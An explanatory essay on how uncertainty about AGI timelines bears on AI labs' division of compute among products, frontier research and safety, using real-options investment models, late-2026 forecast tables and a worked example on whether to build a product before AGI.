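# AGI timeline uncertainty and how AI labs divide resources among products, frontier research and safety

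## What are AI developers dividing, and how uncertain is the date of AGI?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sell access to AI models to businesses and the public. They also try to build more capable models, using much of the same staff and computers, and do research to keep those models from causing serious harm. The work may lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody knows whether or when that will happen, but the companies still have to decide how much to spend on each activity. Economists analyze choices of this kind with real-options theory, which deals with costly, hard-to-reverse investments that an investor can delay or make in stages while information arrives.

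### One stock of chips, three uses

Suppose a developer controls 100,000 AI chips and cannot get more for a year. It has three uses for its *compute*, the industry's word for chips and data-centre time: products, frontier research and safety.

An AI developer can use its chips to serve customers. Whenever someone asks a chatbot a question or gives an AI agent a longer task, the developer runs a trained model on its chips, which is called *inference*. Inference brings in cash within weeks, but only while customers prefer the developer's model to a rival's.

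Capability research, the work of making models more able, uses chips for experiments and training runs that no customer pays for. If the research succeeds, the developer gets a model months or years later that it can sell to more people or at a higher price. Better models also speed up the research itself, and in 2026 this effect became large. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks there was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of the company's own use of AI. It also reports that, over the summer, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used internal coding agents most went from about $1,000 of use a day to more than $7,000. Running a model for these researchers is inference, but it counts as capability research because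 of its purpose.

Safety research is work meant to make models less likely to cause serious harm. It includes tests for dangerous abilities, ways to monitor a model, and training methods that make it do what its developer intends. Some of this work benefits the developer quickly, since a good filter against misuse may allow a company to release a model that it would otherwise hold back. The rest is useful only if much stronger systems arrive and the methods are ready by then. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain that they concentrate at Google DeepMind on methods a developer could apply at short notice to models built as they are today, because they find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. These methods are rougher than some alternatives, which might offer firmer theoretical guarantees but may come too late.

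If the developer moves 10,000 chips from serving customers to running experiments, it loses revenue the next month and can only guess how much a future model will benefit. Moving 10,000 chips from experiments to safety research delays the next model, and the gain is even harder to measure because it consists of harms that never happen. The uses also overlap. Training a model to follow instructions reliably improves the product and may lower the risk of harm, so it could reasonably be counted as either product work or safety research.

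Labs face the same choice with staff and money. An engineer building a shopping feature is not working on training methods, and a dollar spent on products can't be spent on frontier research or safety. But much of the hardware that serves customers one week can run experiments the next, whereas a company needs months to recruit a research team and more months before the team produces much. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) treats compute allocation as one of the places where labs trade safety against capabilities, and wants more people working to increase how much labs are willing to give up for safety.

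A developer can also slow capability research without reassigning the freed chips, which gives safety work more calendar time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to this view over the summer of 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough and that capabilities must advance slowly enough for prevention to keep up.

### Forecasts of AGI in late 2026

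An *AGI timeline* is a probability distribution over the date at which AGI arrives. Comparing timelines takes care because forecasters choose different milestones. Shah and colleagues plan for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Other forecasters ask when AI will take over AI research, which could happen well before AGI. A much more demanding milestone is AI that could sustain itself and multiply if every human died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR calls this nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it may never happen. Their disagreement is largely about robots and physical skills, which AGI as defined here does not require.

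The forecasts in the table below all date from November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Daniel Kokotajlo of the same group and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave their forecasts in a conversation published on November 27 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The forecast by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, comes from *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Several of the forecasters assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

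| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, in Mowshowitz | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team working without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
| Jurkovic | Superintelligence | Median perhaps early 2028 |
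| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, in Patel | AI more competent than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | Over 50 percent before 2029 |
| Erdil, in Patel | The same | About 20 percent before 2029 |
| Erdil, in Patel | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Erdil's two entries show how much a median leaves out. Erdil's median is 2040, but Erdil also gives a one-in-five chance of something more drastic within about two years. A lab that planned only for 2040 would be ignoring that chance.

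Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a feedback loop in which AI does AI research while the stock of chips and the supply of data stay roughly fixed. Better AI uses the same chips more efficiently, which produces still better AI, and so on. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and expects that the remaining weaknesses of current systems, such as their need for huge amounts of data, would then disappear fairly quickly. Erdil doubts that the loop would run for many orders of magnitude before it died out, and sees too little evidence to give that outcome high credence. For the developer with 100,000 chips, they disagree about how much a chip used for capability research adds to progress. If Kokotajlo is right, progress depends less on buying more chips.

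Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's progress in mathematics changed his mind. In 2024 models could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition, and in autumn 2026 AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that such systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI research hardly requires this, because labs want to know whether a new recipe makes training more efficient, and they can find out by trying it. His argument is good to the extent that small experiments predict what happens in a full-sized training run.

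The AI Futures Project relied most on METR's study of Anthropic, from which it estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 percent. Its simpler extrapolations put the automated researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028, and its main model, fitted to the 1.7 estimate, gave a median of February 2027. These methods agree fairly well, but they share inputs. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

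The group's views had already changed twice that year before November. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. Erdil's view has changed too. In an earlier interview, Patel asked why full automation of remote work should take another 30 years. A company that had based a multi-year plan on any of these forecasts would soon have wanted to change it.

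Recent forecasts of AI progress were mostly too slow, which bears on how far to trust such numbers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by group. Superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Todd forecast that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize Problems.

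Other forecasts have been too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, described a takeoff to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75. The 18 months are also only one period, and most of the slow forecasts were wrong for the same reason, which is that the faster trend since 2024 continued. Todd's scores are a reason to distrust late dates based on the old, slower trend, but they don't show whether the present trend will last until AGI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

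### Date, revenue and safety

A developer does not know when AGI will arrive, how soon revenue will follow capability, or whether its safety methods will work. Resolving one of these uncertainties does not necessarily settle the others. A lab might build AGI early, use it mostly for its own research and earn little from it for some time, or it might earn a great deal from systems that fall well short of AGI.

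The evidence on revenue from 2026 is mixed. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and Todd reports that they had reached $100 billion by July. But Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI companies may prove too high, and the large effects on employment and GDP expected from widespread automation have not appeared. Patel (2026) argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that a system like GPT-6 cannot yet automate all white-collar work, and that current models lack basic learning abilities that a job requires. Adoption is also uneven. Bengio and colleagues found that in early 2026 more than half the population used AI in some countries, while probably under a tenth did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

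Experts disagree about safety as widely as they do about dates. Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. Christiano gives the same odds of disaster if developers proceed as fast as they can. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, and has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that achieving very low risk would take many years of slowdown. Lifland also doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, which means making it reliably do what people intend.

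A developer can update its estimate of when AGI will arrive by watching benchmarks and rivals, which takes few resources. It learns about revenue mostly by selling products. It learns whether safety methods work by doing the research, and perhaps not fully until the dangerous systems exist. Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities will not jump far ahead of the compute and effort that go into them, so researchers can test their methods on each generation of models before the next. Irving expects the answers to the most important questions to come too late. Much of the case for deferring safety work depends on which of them is right, since waiting helps only if the developer learns something useful in the meantime.

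### Four terms from investment theory

*Net present value* is the money a project is expected to bring in minus what it costs, with future sums discounted to their value today. If a data centre costs $100 million now and is expected to return $130 million in two years, that return is worth about $107 million today at a discount rate of 10 percent a year. The net present value is therefore about $7 million.

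An *irreversible cost* is spending that the investor cannot recover by dropping the project. A company cannot recover what it spent on electricity for a failed training run, but it can resell its chips for part of what it paid.

A *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. For an old hard drive, it is the chance of failure this month if the drive still worked at the end of last month. Because each month's risk applies only to drives that have survived so far, a constant rate of *h* per year gives a probability of 1 − e^(−*ht*) that the event happens within *t* years. A rate of 0.5 a year gives 39 percent within a year, and a rate of 0.05 gives 5 percent. The median times to the event are about 17 months and 14 years. Counted from December 2026, these medians fall in spring 2028 and autumn 2040, close to Jurkovic's median for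 superintelligence and Erdil's for full automation. In real timelines, the hazard rate varies more over time. Erdil's 20 percent probability before 2029, for example, is about double what a constant rate of 0.05 would give.

A *real option* is the right, without the duty, to make, delay, expand or abandon a real investment. A lab that pays to reserve a building site and a power connection can build a data centre there next year or decide not to. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that society may need "the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, which they say the world lacks. Developing these tools would require resources now but would not oblige anyone to slow down later. An investor who commits today gives up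 the chance to decide later with better information, so a positive net present value is not enough to settle whether to invest now.

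## When does uncertainty favour waiting, and when does it favour investing now?

The chance to decide later can be worth a lot, even if the investment already looks good. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a firm that can build a widget factory for $800. The factory opens at once and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the factory is worth $1,100 today, so building it now has a net present value of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, the net present value is $386, which is $86 more than building now.

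If the firm waits, it loses this year's widget, worth $100, but paying the $800 a year later saves it just under $73 in today's money. There is also a one-half chance that the price falls and the factory is worth only $550, in which case not having built it saves the firm $250 next year. That chance is worth just under $114 today.

The high price of $150 doesn't affect this calculation. If it were $200 instead, building now and waiting would both be worth $250 more, and the gap between them would still be $86. Economists call this the *bad news principle*, because only the bad outcomes affect the choice between investing now and waiting. *Investment under Uncertainty* reports an experiment in which students and professional traders made decisions of this kind, and their behaviour was broadly in line with the options model.

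The firm should still build now if the factory costs less than $642, because the year of sales lost by waiting is then worth more than the protection against a fall in price. At a cost of $800, it should build now if the chance of a price rise is above 88 percent.

### The investment trigger

Unlike the widget firm, which learns everything after a year, an investor in the standard model never stops receiving new information. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, working paper 1982, journal article 1986) introduced the model, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made it a centrepiece of their 1994 textbook. The investor can pay a fixed, unrecoverable cost *I* at any time to receive a project worth *V*, and the opportunity never expires. The investor knows today's *V*, but *V* follows a random walk in percentage terms, rising or falling by an unpredictable percentage in each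 short period. Its *volatility*, *s*, is the standard deviation of these changes over a year, which is about 20 percent for the stock market.

Since the opportunity looks the same on every date, the best plan is to invest when *V* first reaches some target *C*. The investor then gains *C* − *I*. A higher target brings a larger gain, but later, and perhaps never. McDonald and Siegel use the fact that one dollar payable when *V* first reaches *C* is worth (*V*/*C*)^*b* today, where *b* is a number greater than 1. The whole plan is therefore worth

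(*C* − *I*) × (*V*/*C*)^*b*.

Raising the target by 1 percent increases the gain by *C*/(*C* − *I*) percent and lowers the value of each dollar of it by about *b* percent. At the best target these two effects are equal, so *C*/(*C* − *I*) = *b*, which rearranges to

*C* = *I* × *b*/(*b* − 1).

This is the *investment trigger*, the project value at which investing now beats waiting.

To find *b*, consider the claim to one dollar when *V* reaches *C*. It pays nothing before then, so its value must grow on average at the discount rate *r*. That value is proportional to *V*^*b*, and *V*^*b* grows for two reasons. One is the drift in *V*. If the finished project pays out a fraction *d* of its value each year, as a share pays a dividend, then *V* itself grows at *r* − *d*, which adds (*r* − *d*)*b* to the growth of *V*^*b*. The other reason is volatility. Suppose that *b* is 2 and that *V* starts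 at 1 and moves up or down by 10 percent. The average of *V* is still 1, but *V*² becomes 1.21 or 0.81, for an average of 1.01. In general, volatility adds ½*s*²*b*(*b* − 1). The total must equal *r*, so *b* is the positive root of

½*s*²*b*(*b* − 1) + (*r* − *d*)*b* − *r* = 0.

Pindyck sets both *r* and *d* to 4 percent. With volatility of 20 percent, the equation becomes *b*(*b* − 1) = 2, so *b* is 2 and the trigger is twice the cost. An investor should therefore wait on a project that costs $100 million and is worth $190 million. With volatility of 60 percent, *b* is about 1.19 and the trigger is 6.3 times the cost.

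An investor who waits gives up the payout, so a higher payout rate (*d*) favours investing sooner. If *d* rises from 4 to 8 percent, with volatility at 20 percent, the trigger falls from 2 times the cost to 1.4 times. If *d* were zero, investors would lose nothing by waiting and would never invest.

Some projects that investors put off never go ahead. When *r* equals *d*, the project's value has no upward drift, and the chance that it ever reaches the trigger is *V*/*C*. A project worth exactly its cost today has a 50 percent chance of ever reaching a trigger of 2 and about a 16 percent chance of reaching one of 6.3. With *b* at 2, McDonald and Siegel value the right to invest in this project at 25 cents per dollar of cost, even though the net present value of investing today is zero.

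The exact multiples are less reliable than the direction of the effect. They depend heavily on the volatility estimate, as the jump from 2 to 6.3 shows, and a new technology has no price history from which to estimate volatility. Pindyck explains that an investor can infer the discount rate from the market only if some traded asset moves in step with the project, as oil futures do for an oil company. For a new product unlike any existing one, the theory gives no correct rate, and AGI is much more like such a product than like oil. McDonald and Siegel add that if a project's value moves with the stock market, higher volatility also raises the return that investors demand, which can lower the value of the option to wait.

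### Opportunities that can vanish

Because few real opportunities last forever, McDonald and Siegel also consider a project whose value can drop to zero at any moment, at a constant hazard rate *h*. For an investor who is still waiting, this is the same as an option that expires at an unknown date. The investor gets the dollar at the target only if the opportunity survives until then. To compensate for that risk, the claim has to grow at *r* + *h* while it survives, so the last *r* in the equation becomes *r* + *h* and the rest stays the same.

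The table shows the trigger as a multiple of cost for the two hazard rates from the earlier timelines example, 0.05 a year (a median wait of about 14 years) and 0.5 a year (about 17 months). The discount and payout rates are both 4 percent.

| Volatility | No hazard | Hazard rate 0.05 | Hazard rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 60 percent | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.8 |

At 60 percent volatility and a hazard rate of 0.5, *b* rises to 2.3 and the trigger falls from 6.3 to 1.8 times the cost. An investor who will probably lose the chance within a year and a half has little reason to wait for a much better price.

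A high hazard rate does not always speed investment. It lowers the level that *V* has to reach, but it may also reduce *V* itself. A firm that has already built its plant loses nothing if its building permit lapses, but the plant may become worthless if somebody invents a better product. McDonald and Siegel mention high-technology firms, which can lose their market to a more advanced version of their product before or after they launch.

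Without a hazard, a profit that averages $1 a year forever is worth $25 at a discount rate of 4 percent. If the profit stops when the event happens, and the hazard rate is 0.5, it is worth only $1.85. At 60 percent volatility, the firm should invest once yearly profit reaches about 25 cents per dollar of cost without the hazard, or about 95 cents with it. The hazard therefore lowers the required ratio of value to cost by almost three quarters but nearly quadruples the required profit. Before applying the model to a product that AGI might replace, one has to ask whether AGI would end only the chance to invest or also the income from having invested.

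### Information that comes only from investing

So far the investor has learned by watching, but in research much of the information comes from doing the work. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, study a project with a series of stages. Each stage costs money and reveals more about the final benefit, which the investor receives only after completing them all. The investor can stop at any point, but learns nothing by pausing because nothing changes while the project is idle.

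When a firm can pay for a project in stages, more uncertainty is a reason to go ahead. The firm might lose money on average if it had to finish the project whatever happened, but it can pay for the next stage, then continue if the results are good and stop if they are bad. In oil exploration, for example, a seismic test costs much less than a rig, and it may be worth buying even where a rig would lose money on average.

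Roberts and Weitzman derive a rule based on three quantities: the expected remaining cost *K*, the expected benefit *m*, and the standard deviation *σ* of the benefit. The investor should continue as long as *K* is no larger than the average of the values above *m* in a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation *σ*. With no uncertainty, this reduces to the ordinary rule that the benefit must cover the remaining cost. If *σ* equals *K*, an expected benefit of about 30 percent of the remaining cost is enough. If *σ* is more than about 1.25 times *K*, the investor should continue even if the expected benefit is slightly below zero.

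These numbers depend on an assumption about how fast uncertainty shrinks. Roberts and Weitzman assume that *σ* falls in proportion to the remaining cost, so a project with half its costs still ahead has half its uncertainty left. They justify this partly on the grounds that it gives a neat solution and partly on the grounds that economists knew little about how uncertainty narrows in real research. If the early stages revealed almost nothing, there would be much less reason to pay for them.

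A research project can also face uncertainty that resolves by itself. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, separates *technical uncertainty*, about how much work a project will need, from *input-cost uncertainty*, about what labour and materials will cost. In his example of technical uncertainty, a project's first phase costs $1, after which the project is equally likely to be finished or to need a second phase costing $4. The finished project is worth $2.80 and its expected cost is $3, so it looks like a bad investment. But the firm can stop if the project needs the second phase. It then pays $1 for an even chance of $2.80, an average gain of 40 cents.

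Uncertainty about input costs can instead favour waiting. Suppose a project worth $3.20 costs $3 today and will cost either $2 or $4 next year, with equal odds. Investing now earns 20 cents. Waiting, and investing only if the cost falls, earns 60 cents on average. A lab unsure what chips will cost next year may likewise gain by waiting. A lab that doubts whether a training method will work at full scale has a reason to invest now, because it has to run experiments to find out.

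Pindyck then combines the two kinds of uncertainty in one model. A finished project is worth $10 million, the firm can spend up to $2 million a year on it, and the interest rate is 5 percent. With no uncertainty, the firm should start if the expected cost is below $8.9 million. Technical uncertainty as large as the expected cost raises this limit to $13.8 million. Input-cost volatility of 20 percent a year lowers it to $4.9 million. With both, the limit is $7.6 million, so the firm should be more cautious than if it faced no uncertainty. If input-cost volatility is only 10 percent, the combined limit is $10.2 million and technical uncertainty has the larger effect. Pindyck expects input costs to matter more in most large industrial projects, and technical uncertainty to matter more in some research and development.

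The argument for starting early also assumes that the firm can't get the information from somebody else. If a rival is about to run the same experiment and publish the result, the firm may do better to wait for it.

### Long construction and follow-on investments

A power station or a large data centre may take years to build. Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed in 1996 that if the lag is long enough, more uncertainty can make a firm invest slightly earlier, the reverse of the usual effect. This is because a firm that waits for good news before it starts will miss some of the good times while it builds, and a firm that starts early can still stop if the news is bad. *Investment under uncertainty with implementation delay* describes this ability to stop as an option to abandon that the delay creates.

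A firm is considering a plant that takes two years to build. It costs $30 million to start and another $30 million a year later, when the firm will know the demand and can abandon the plant instead of paying. The market closes after seven years, so a plant started now sells for five years and one started next year sells for four. If the plant would earn $20 million a year in a good market and nothing in a bad one, with equal odds, then ignoring interest, starting now is worth $5 million on average and waiting is worth $10 million. If it would instead earn $40 million a year in a good market and lose $20 million a year in a bad one, average annual earnings are unchanged, but starting now is worth $55 million and waiting $50 million. The extra year of sales in a good market is now worth more, while the most the firm can lose by starting early is still $30 million.

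The bad news principle therefore fails when building takes a long time, because the good outcome now affects the choice. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) solves a modified version of Bar-Ilan and Strange's model. If the lag is short, uncertainty reduces investment. If it is long enough, a moderate amount of uncertainty increases investment and a larger amount reduces it, and a longer lag widens the range in which uncertainty increases investment. *Implementation lag and the investment decision* (Sarkar and Zhang, 2013) finds that longer lags and greater uncertainty can lower the trigger if the firm can recover enough of its cost or the project grows fast enough. In *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, uncertainty changes neither when the firm invests nor how much if the discount rate is zero and the lag exceeds a certain length. The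 ordinary argument for waiting therefore still applies to a firm that cannot abandon a half-built plant or that builds quickly.

Uncertainty about construction time tends to favour investing. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a dollar that arrives in exactly five years is worth about 61 cents today. A dollar that arrives either now or in ten years, with equal odds, is worth about 68 cents, because arriving five years earlier adds more to its present value than arriving five years later removes. Jeon and Nishihara (2025), in *Certainty equivalent and uncertainty premium of time-to-build*, calculate how much of this uncertainty would offset the discouraging effect of volatile demand.

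An early investment may also create a *growth option*, a later opportunity open only to those who made the first investment. Greater uncertainty about the later market can then make investing early more attractive. Suppose that entering a market costs $50 million and brings in $40 million. A year later, a firm that has entered can spend $100 million on an expansion worth either $120 million or $80 million, with equal odds. It will expand only in the good case, so the growth option is worth $10 million and the firm breaks even overall. If the expansion is worth either $150 million or $50 million instead, the option is worth $25 million and the firm gains $15 million overall.

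An unprofitable first investment is worth making for the option to expand later (the growth option) only if latecomers can't expand on the same terms. If they could, the firm would skip the first step, wait a year and expand if the market was good. In Nalin Kulatilaka and Enrico Perotti's 1998 model, investing early lowers a firm's costs, which keeps rivals out or makes them produce less, so the firm takes a larger share of a market that turns out to be big. Uncertainty raises the value of both waiting and the growth option. The growth option gains more if the early investor's advantage is large, so the firm should invest, but with a small advantage it should often wait. *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* (Mason and Weeds, 2003) also finds that uncertainty can lead to earlier investment when being first has an advantage and firms' investments affect one another's profits.

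Growth options are easy to claim but hard to check, because nearly any unprofitable project might lead to something better. A manager who makes this argument should be able to name the later investment, explain why others couldn't make it, and give a rough estimate of its value.

### A single breakthrough

When a project's value drifts steadily, the firm gets a little news every day and can wait for a somewhat better price. When the value depends on a breakthrough, it may hardly change for years and then change completely in a month. Before the breakthrough there is no gradual improvement to wait for, so the firm either invests now or holds off until the breakthrough happens.

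Suppose a project costs $100 million, and a breakthrough with a yearly hazard rate of *h* is equally likely to make it worth $300 million or $20 million. If a firm can still invest for $100 million after seeing the outcome, it should invest beforehand only if the yearly profit until the breakthrough covers the interest on the cost ($4 million at 4 percent) plus the expected yearly loss from the bad outcome (*h* × ½ × $80 million). The required profit is $6 million a year at a hazard rate of 0.05 and $24 million at 0.5. The $300 million outcome does not affect the required profit, because a firm that waits can still invest if that outcome occurs.

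Now suppose the breakthrough closes the market to everyone who has not yet invested. Waiting is then worth nothing, and the firm should invest whenever the net present value is positive. At a hazard rate of 0.05, it needs a profit of only $1 million a year until the breakthrough, and at 0.5 it should invest even if it earns nothing before then. So expecting the breakthrough sooner makes waiting more attractive if firms can still invest afterwards and less attractive if they can't. Much of the disagreement over how labs should respond to short AGI timelines depends on whether they could still invest after the breakthrough.

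Stokey (2013) studied a single pending change in government policy and found that the best strategy always includes some delay. If the policy decision is still far off, however, a firm can keep investing for a while before it starts to wait.

Investors who are unsure of the hazard rate learn something about it when a breakthrough fails to arrive, and the only drawback of learning this way is the delay. Someone who initially thinks annual rates of 0.5 and 0.05 are equally likely should give the higher rate a probability of 39 percent after one year without a breakthrough and 29 percent after two.

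These calculations assume that the investor can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. Delaney considers *Knightian uncertainty*, in which the investor cannot settle on a single set of probabilities. If the payoff is a lump sum, an investor who dislikes this uncertainty accepts a lower trigger, because pessimism about the future makes waiting look worse. A delay between investing and operating can reverse the result, because the investor is then also pessimistic about what the project will be worth when it opens.

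### Can the theory be wrong?

If a theory can predict both delay and haste, no behaviour would count against it unless economists say in advance which conditions apply. They could otherwise explain a company's delay by the option to wait, and its haste by a growth option, a construction lag or the value of learning.

The simple version of the theory is testable and has held up fairly well. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996) found that, in a panel of US manufacturing firms, those facing more uncertainty invested less, as theories of irreversible investment imply. It also tested for the positive effect that some theories predict because firms can adjust their output to good and bad conditions, and found none. This is decent evidence about ordinary factories and equipment, but it has less bearing on research projects, where a firm has to invest in order to learn.

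To test the theory on a particular company, one has to establish several things before looking at what the company did: how much of the cost it could recover, whether it would learn the same thing by waiting, whether it could stop halfway, and whether the opportunity would still be there later on the same terms. The measure of uncertainty also has to come from something other than the company's investment, or the argument is circular. Even if the prediction is correct, there may be another explanation, since a company short of cash will also delay. The table gives the predicted effect once the conditions are fixed.

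| What is uncertain | Condition | Predicted effect of more uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Project value, drifting steadily | The cost is irreversible and the opportunity lasts | Wait |
| Project value, drifting steadily | The opportunity may vanish | Wait, but for a much smaller margin |
| Price of inputs | Prices change whether or not the firm invests | Wait |
| Difficulty of the work | Only doing the work reveals it, and the firm can stop | Start sooner |
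| Demand, for a project that takes long to build | The firm can abandon construction | Start sooner, at moderate levels of uncertainty |
| Construction time | The average time stays the same | Start sooner |
| Size of a later market | Early investors have a large advantage in it | Invest sooner |
| Outcome of one breakthrough | Firms can still invest afterwards on the same terms | Wait, unless profits before it are high |
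| Outcome of one breakthrough | Only those who have already invested can benefit | Invest now if net present value is positive |
| The probabilities themselves | The investor dislikes ambiguity and the payoff is an immediate lump sum | Invest sooner |

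## Why build products if AGI may arrive soon?

A developer must invest money, chips and engineers' time in a product before selling it. If AGI makes the product obsolete within two years, the developer may never recover the investment. It could instead put everything into research, or wait until it knows more about when AGI will arrive. The best choice depends mainly on how much of the investment would still be useful after AGI.

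### An illustration

Suppose a lab can build a product for $100 million. The product earns $30 million a year, after running costs, until AGI arrives and the income stops. The lab discounts future money at 10 percent a year. It thinks the hazard rate of AGI is equally likely to be 0.5 a year (the fast case) or 0.05 a year (the slow case). These numbers are made up for illustration.

If an income has a constant hazard rate of ending, its present value is the yearly amount divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard rate. The product is worth 30/0.6, or $50 million, in the fast case and 30/0.15, or $200 million, in the slow case. The average is $125 million, so building now has a net present value of $25 million.

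If the lab waits a year, it will know which hazard rate is right and will build only in the slow case, for a gain of $100 million. The slow case has a 50 percent chance, there is a 95 percent chance that AGI still hasn't arrived by then, and a dollar next year is worth about 90 cents today. Waiting is therefore worth about $43 million, and the lab should wait.

The assumption that a year would settle the question is probably too optimistic. But even if the lab learned only whether AGI had arrived, and built the product next year if it had not, waiting would be worth about $29 million, slightly more than building now. In the fast case, there is a 39 percent chance that AGI arrives during the year and the lab avoids a bad investment.

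So far the product has had no value to the lab once AGI arrives. Suppose instead that it makes the lab's position worth $100 million more at that point. The lab might have users, data, a sales network or cash that it would otherwise lack. This extra value is worth $83 million today in the fast case and $33 million in the slow case, where it comes much later. The product is then worth $133 million in the fast case and $233 million in the slow case, and building now gains $83 million on average. Waiting gains about $67 million, so the lab should build now.

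The table varies the value left when AGI arrives. The two middle columns assume equal odds of the fast and slow cases. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Value left when AGI arrives | Gain from building now | Gain from waiting a year | Build now if the chance of the fast case is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 43 | Below 22 percent |
| 25 | 40 | 47 | Below 34 percent |
| 50 | 54 | 50 | Below 66 percent |
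| 100 | 83 | 67 | Anything |

With even odds of the fast case, the lab should build now if the product leaves it with more than about $41 million. Above $60 million, the product covers its cost even in the fast case, so the lab should build whatever the odds. News about AGI could not change that decision, and the lab would only lose income by waiting for it.

The value left may also depend on who builds AGI. A large user base might be worth $100 million to the lab that builds AGI first and nothing to the others. A lab that gives itself a 40 percent chance of being first should value it at $40 million, which leaves the decision very close.

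### What a product could leave behind

Product revenue can pay for research. In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalls that after GPT-3 the company needed much more money to build GPT-4. Models would soon cost a billion dollars each, which is hard to fund as pure science, so OpenAI looked for a business that could sustain the investment. Altman made a similar argument in October 2025, when critics asked why a company that talked about curing cancer was launching a video app. According to Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site, he replied that almost all of OpenAI's research effort was on AGI, and that new products would "hopefully make some money given all that compute need".

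However, it is easy to count revenue twice. The illustration already includes the $30 million a year, so this income adds to the value left behind only if each dollar is worth more than a dollar to the lab. This is true if the lab has good research to do and cannot raise enough money for it elsewhere. If investors would pay for the research anyway, the lab does not need a product to fund it.

A lab also learns from what happens when people use its models. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman favours shipping early so that society can tell companies what it wants from the technology. In a November 2025 interview with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, Patel argued that use also makes systems safer. He said that aeroplanes crash less often than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, mostly because people used these systems, noticed failures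 and corrected them. He saw no reason why AGI should be different. Sutskever said he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance, because even people who work on AI find it hard to imagine much more powerful systems until they see them.

This information comes only from doing the work, which favours starting early. But a lab does not always have to do the work itself, since every developer can learn from a rival's chatbot failing in public. A lab's own usage records are private, so they are a better reason to have a product than the general benefits of releasing AI. The lessons must also still apply to AGI, which is more likely if capabilities grow steadily, as Shah and colleagues assume, than if a new kind of system replaces today's models.

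Coding tools contribute most directly to research because the lab's own staff can use the model it sells. METR's study of Anthropic attributed most of the company's faster progress to its use of AI, which is good evidence that this effect was large by 2026. Unlike the product in the illustration, a coding tool may make AGI arrive sooner. This would shorten the period in which the lab can sell the tool but improve its chance of reaching AGI first.

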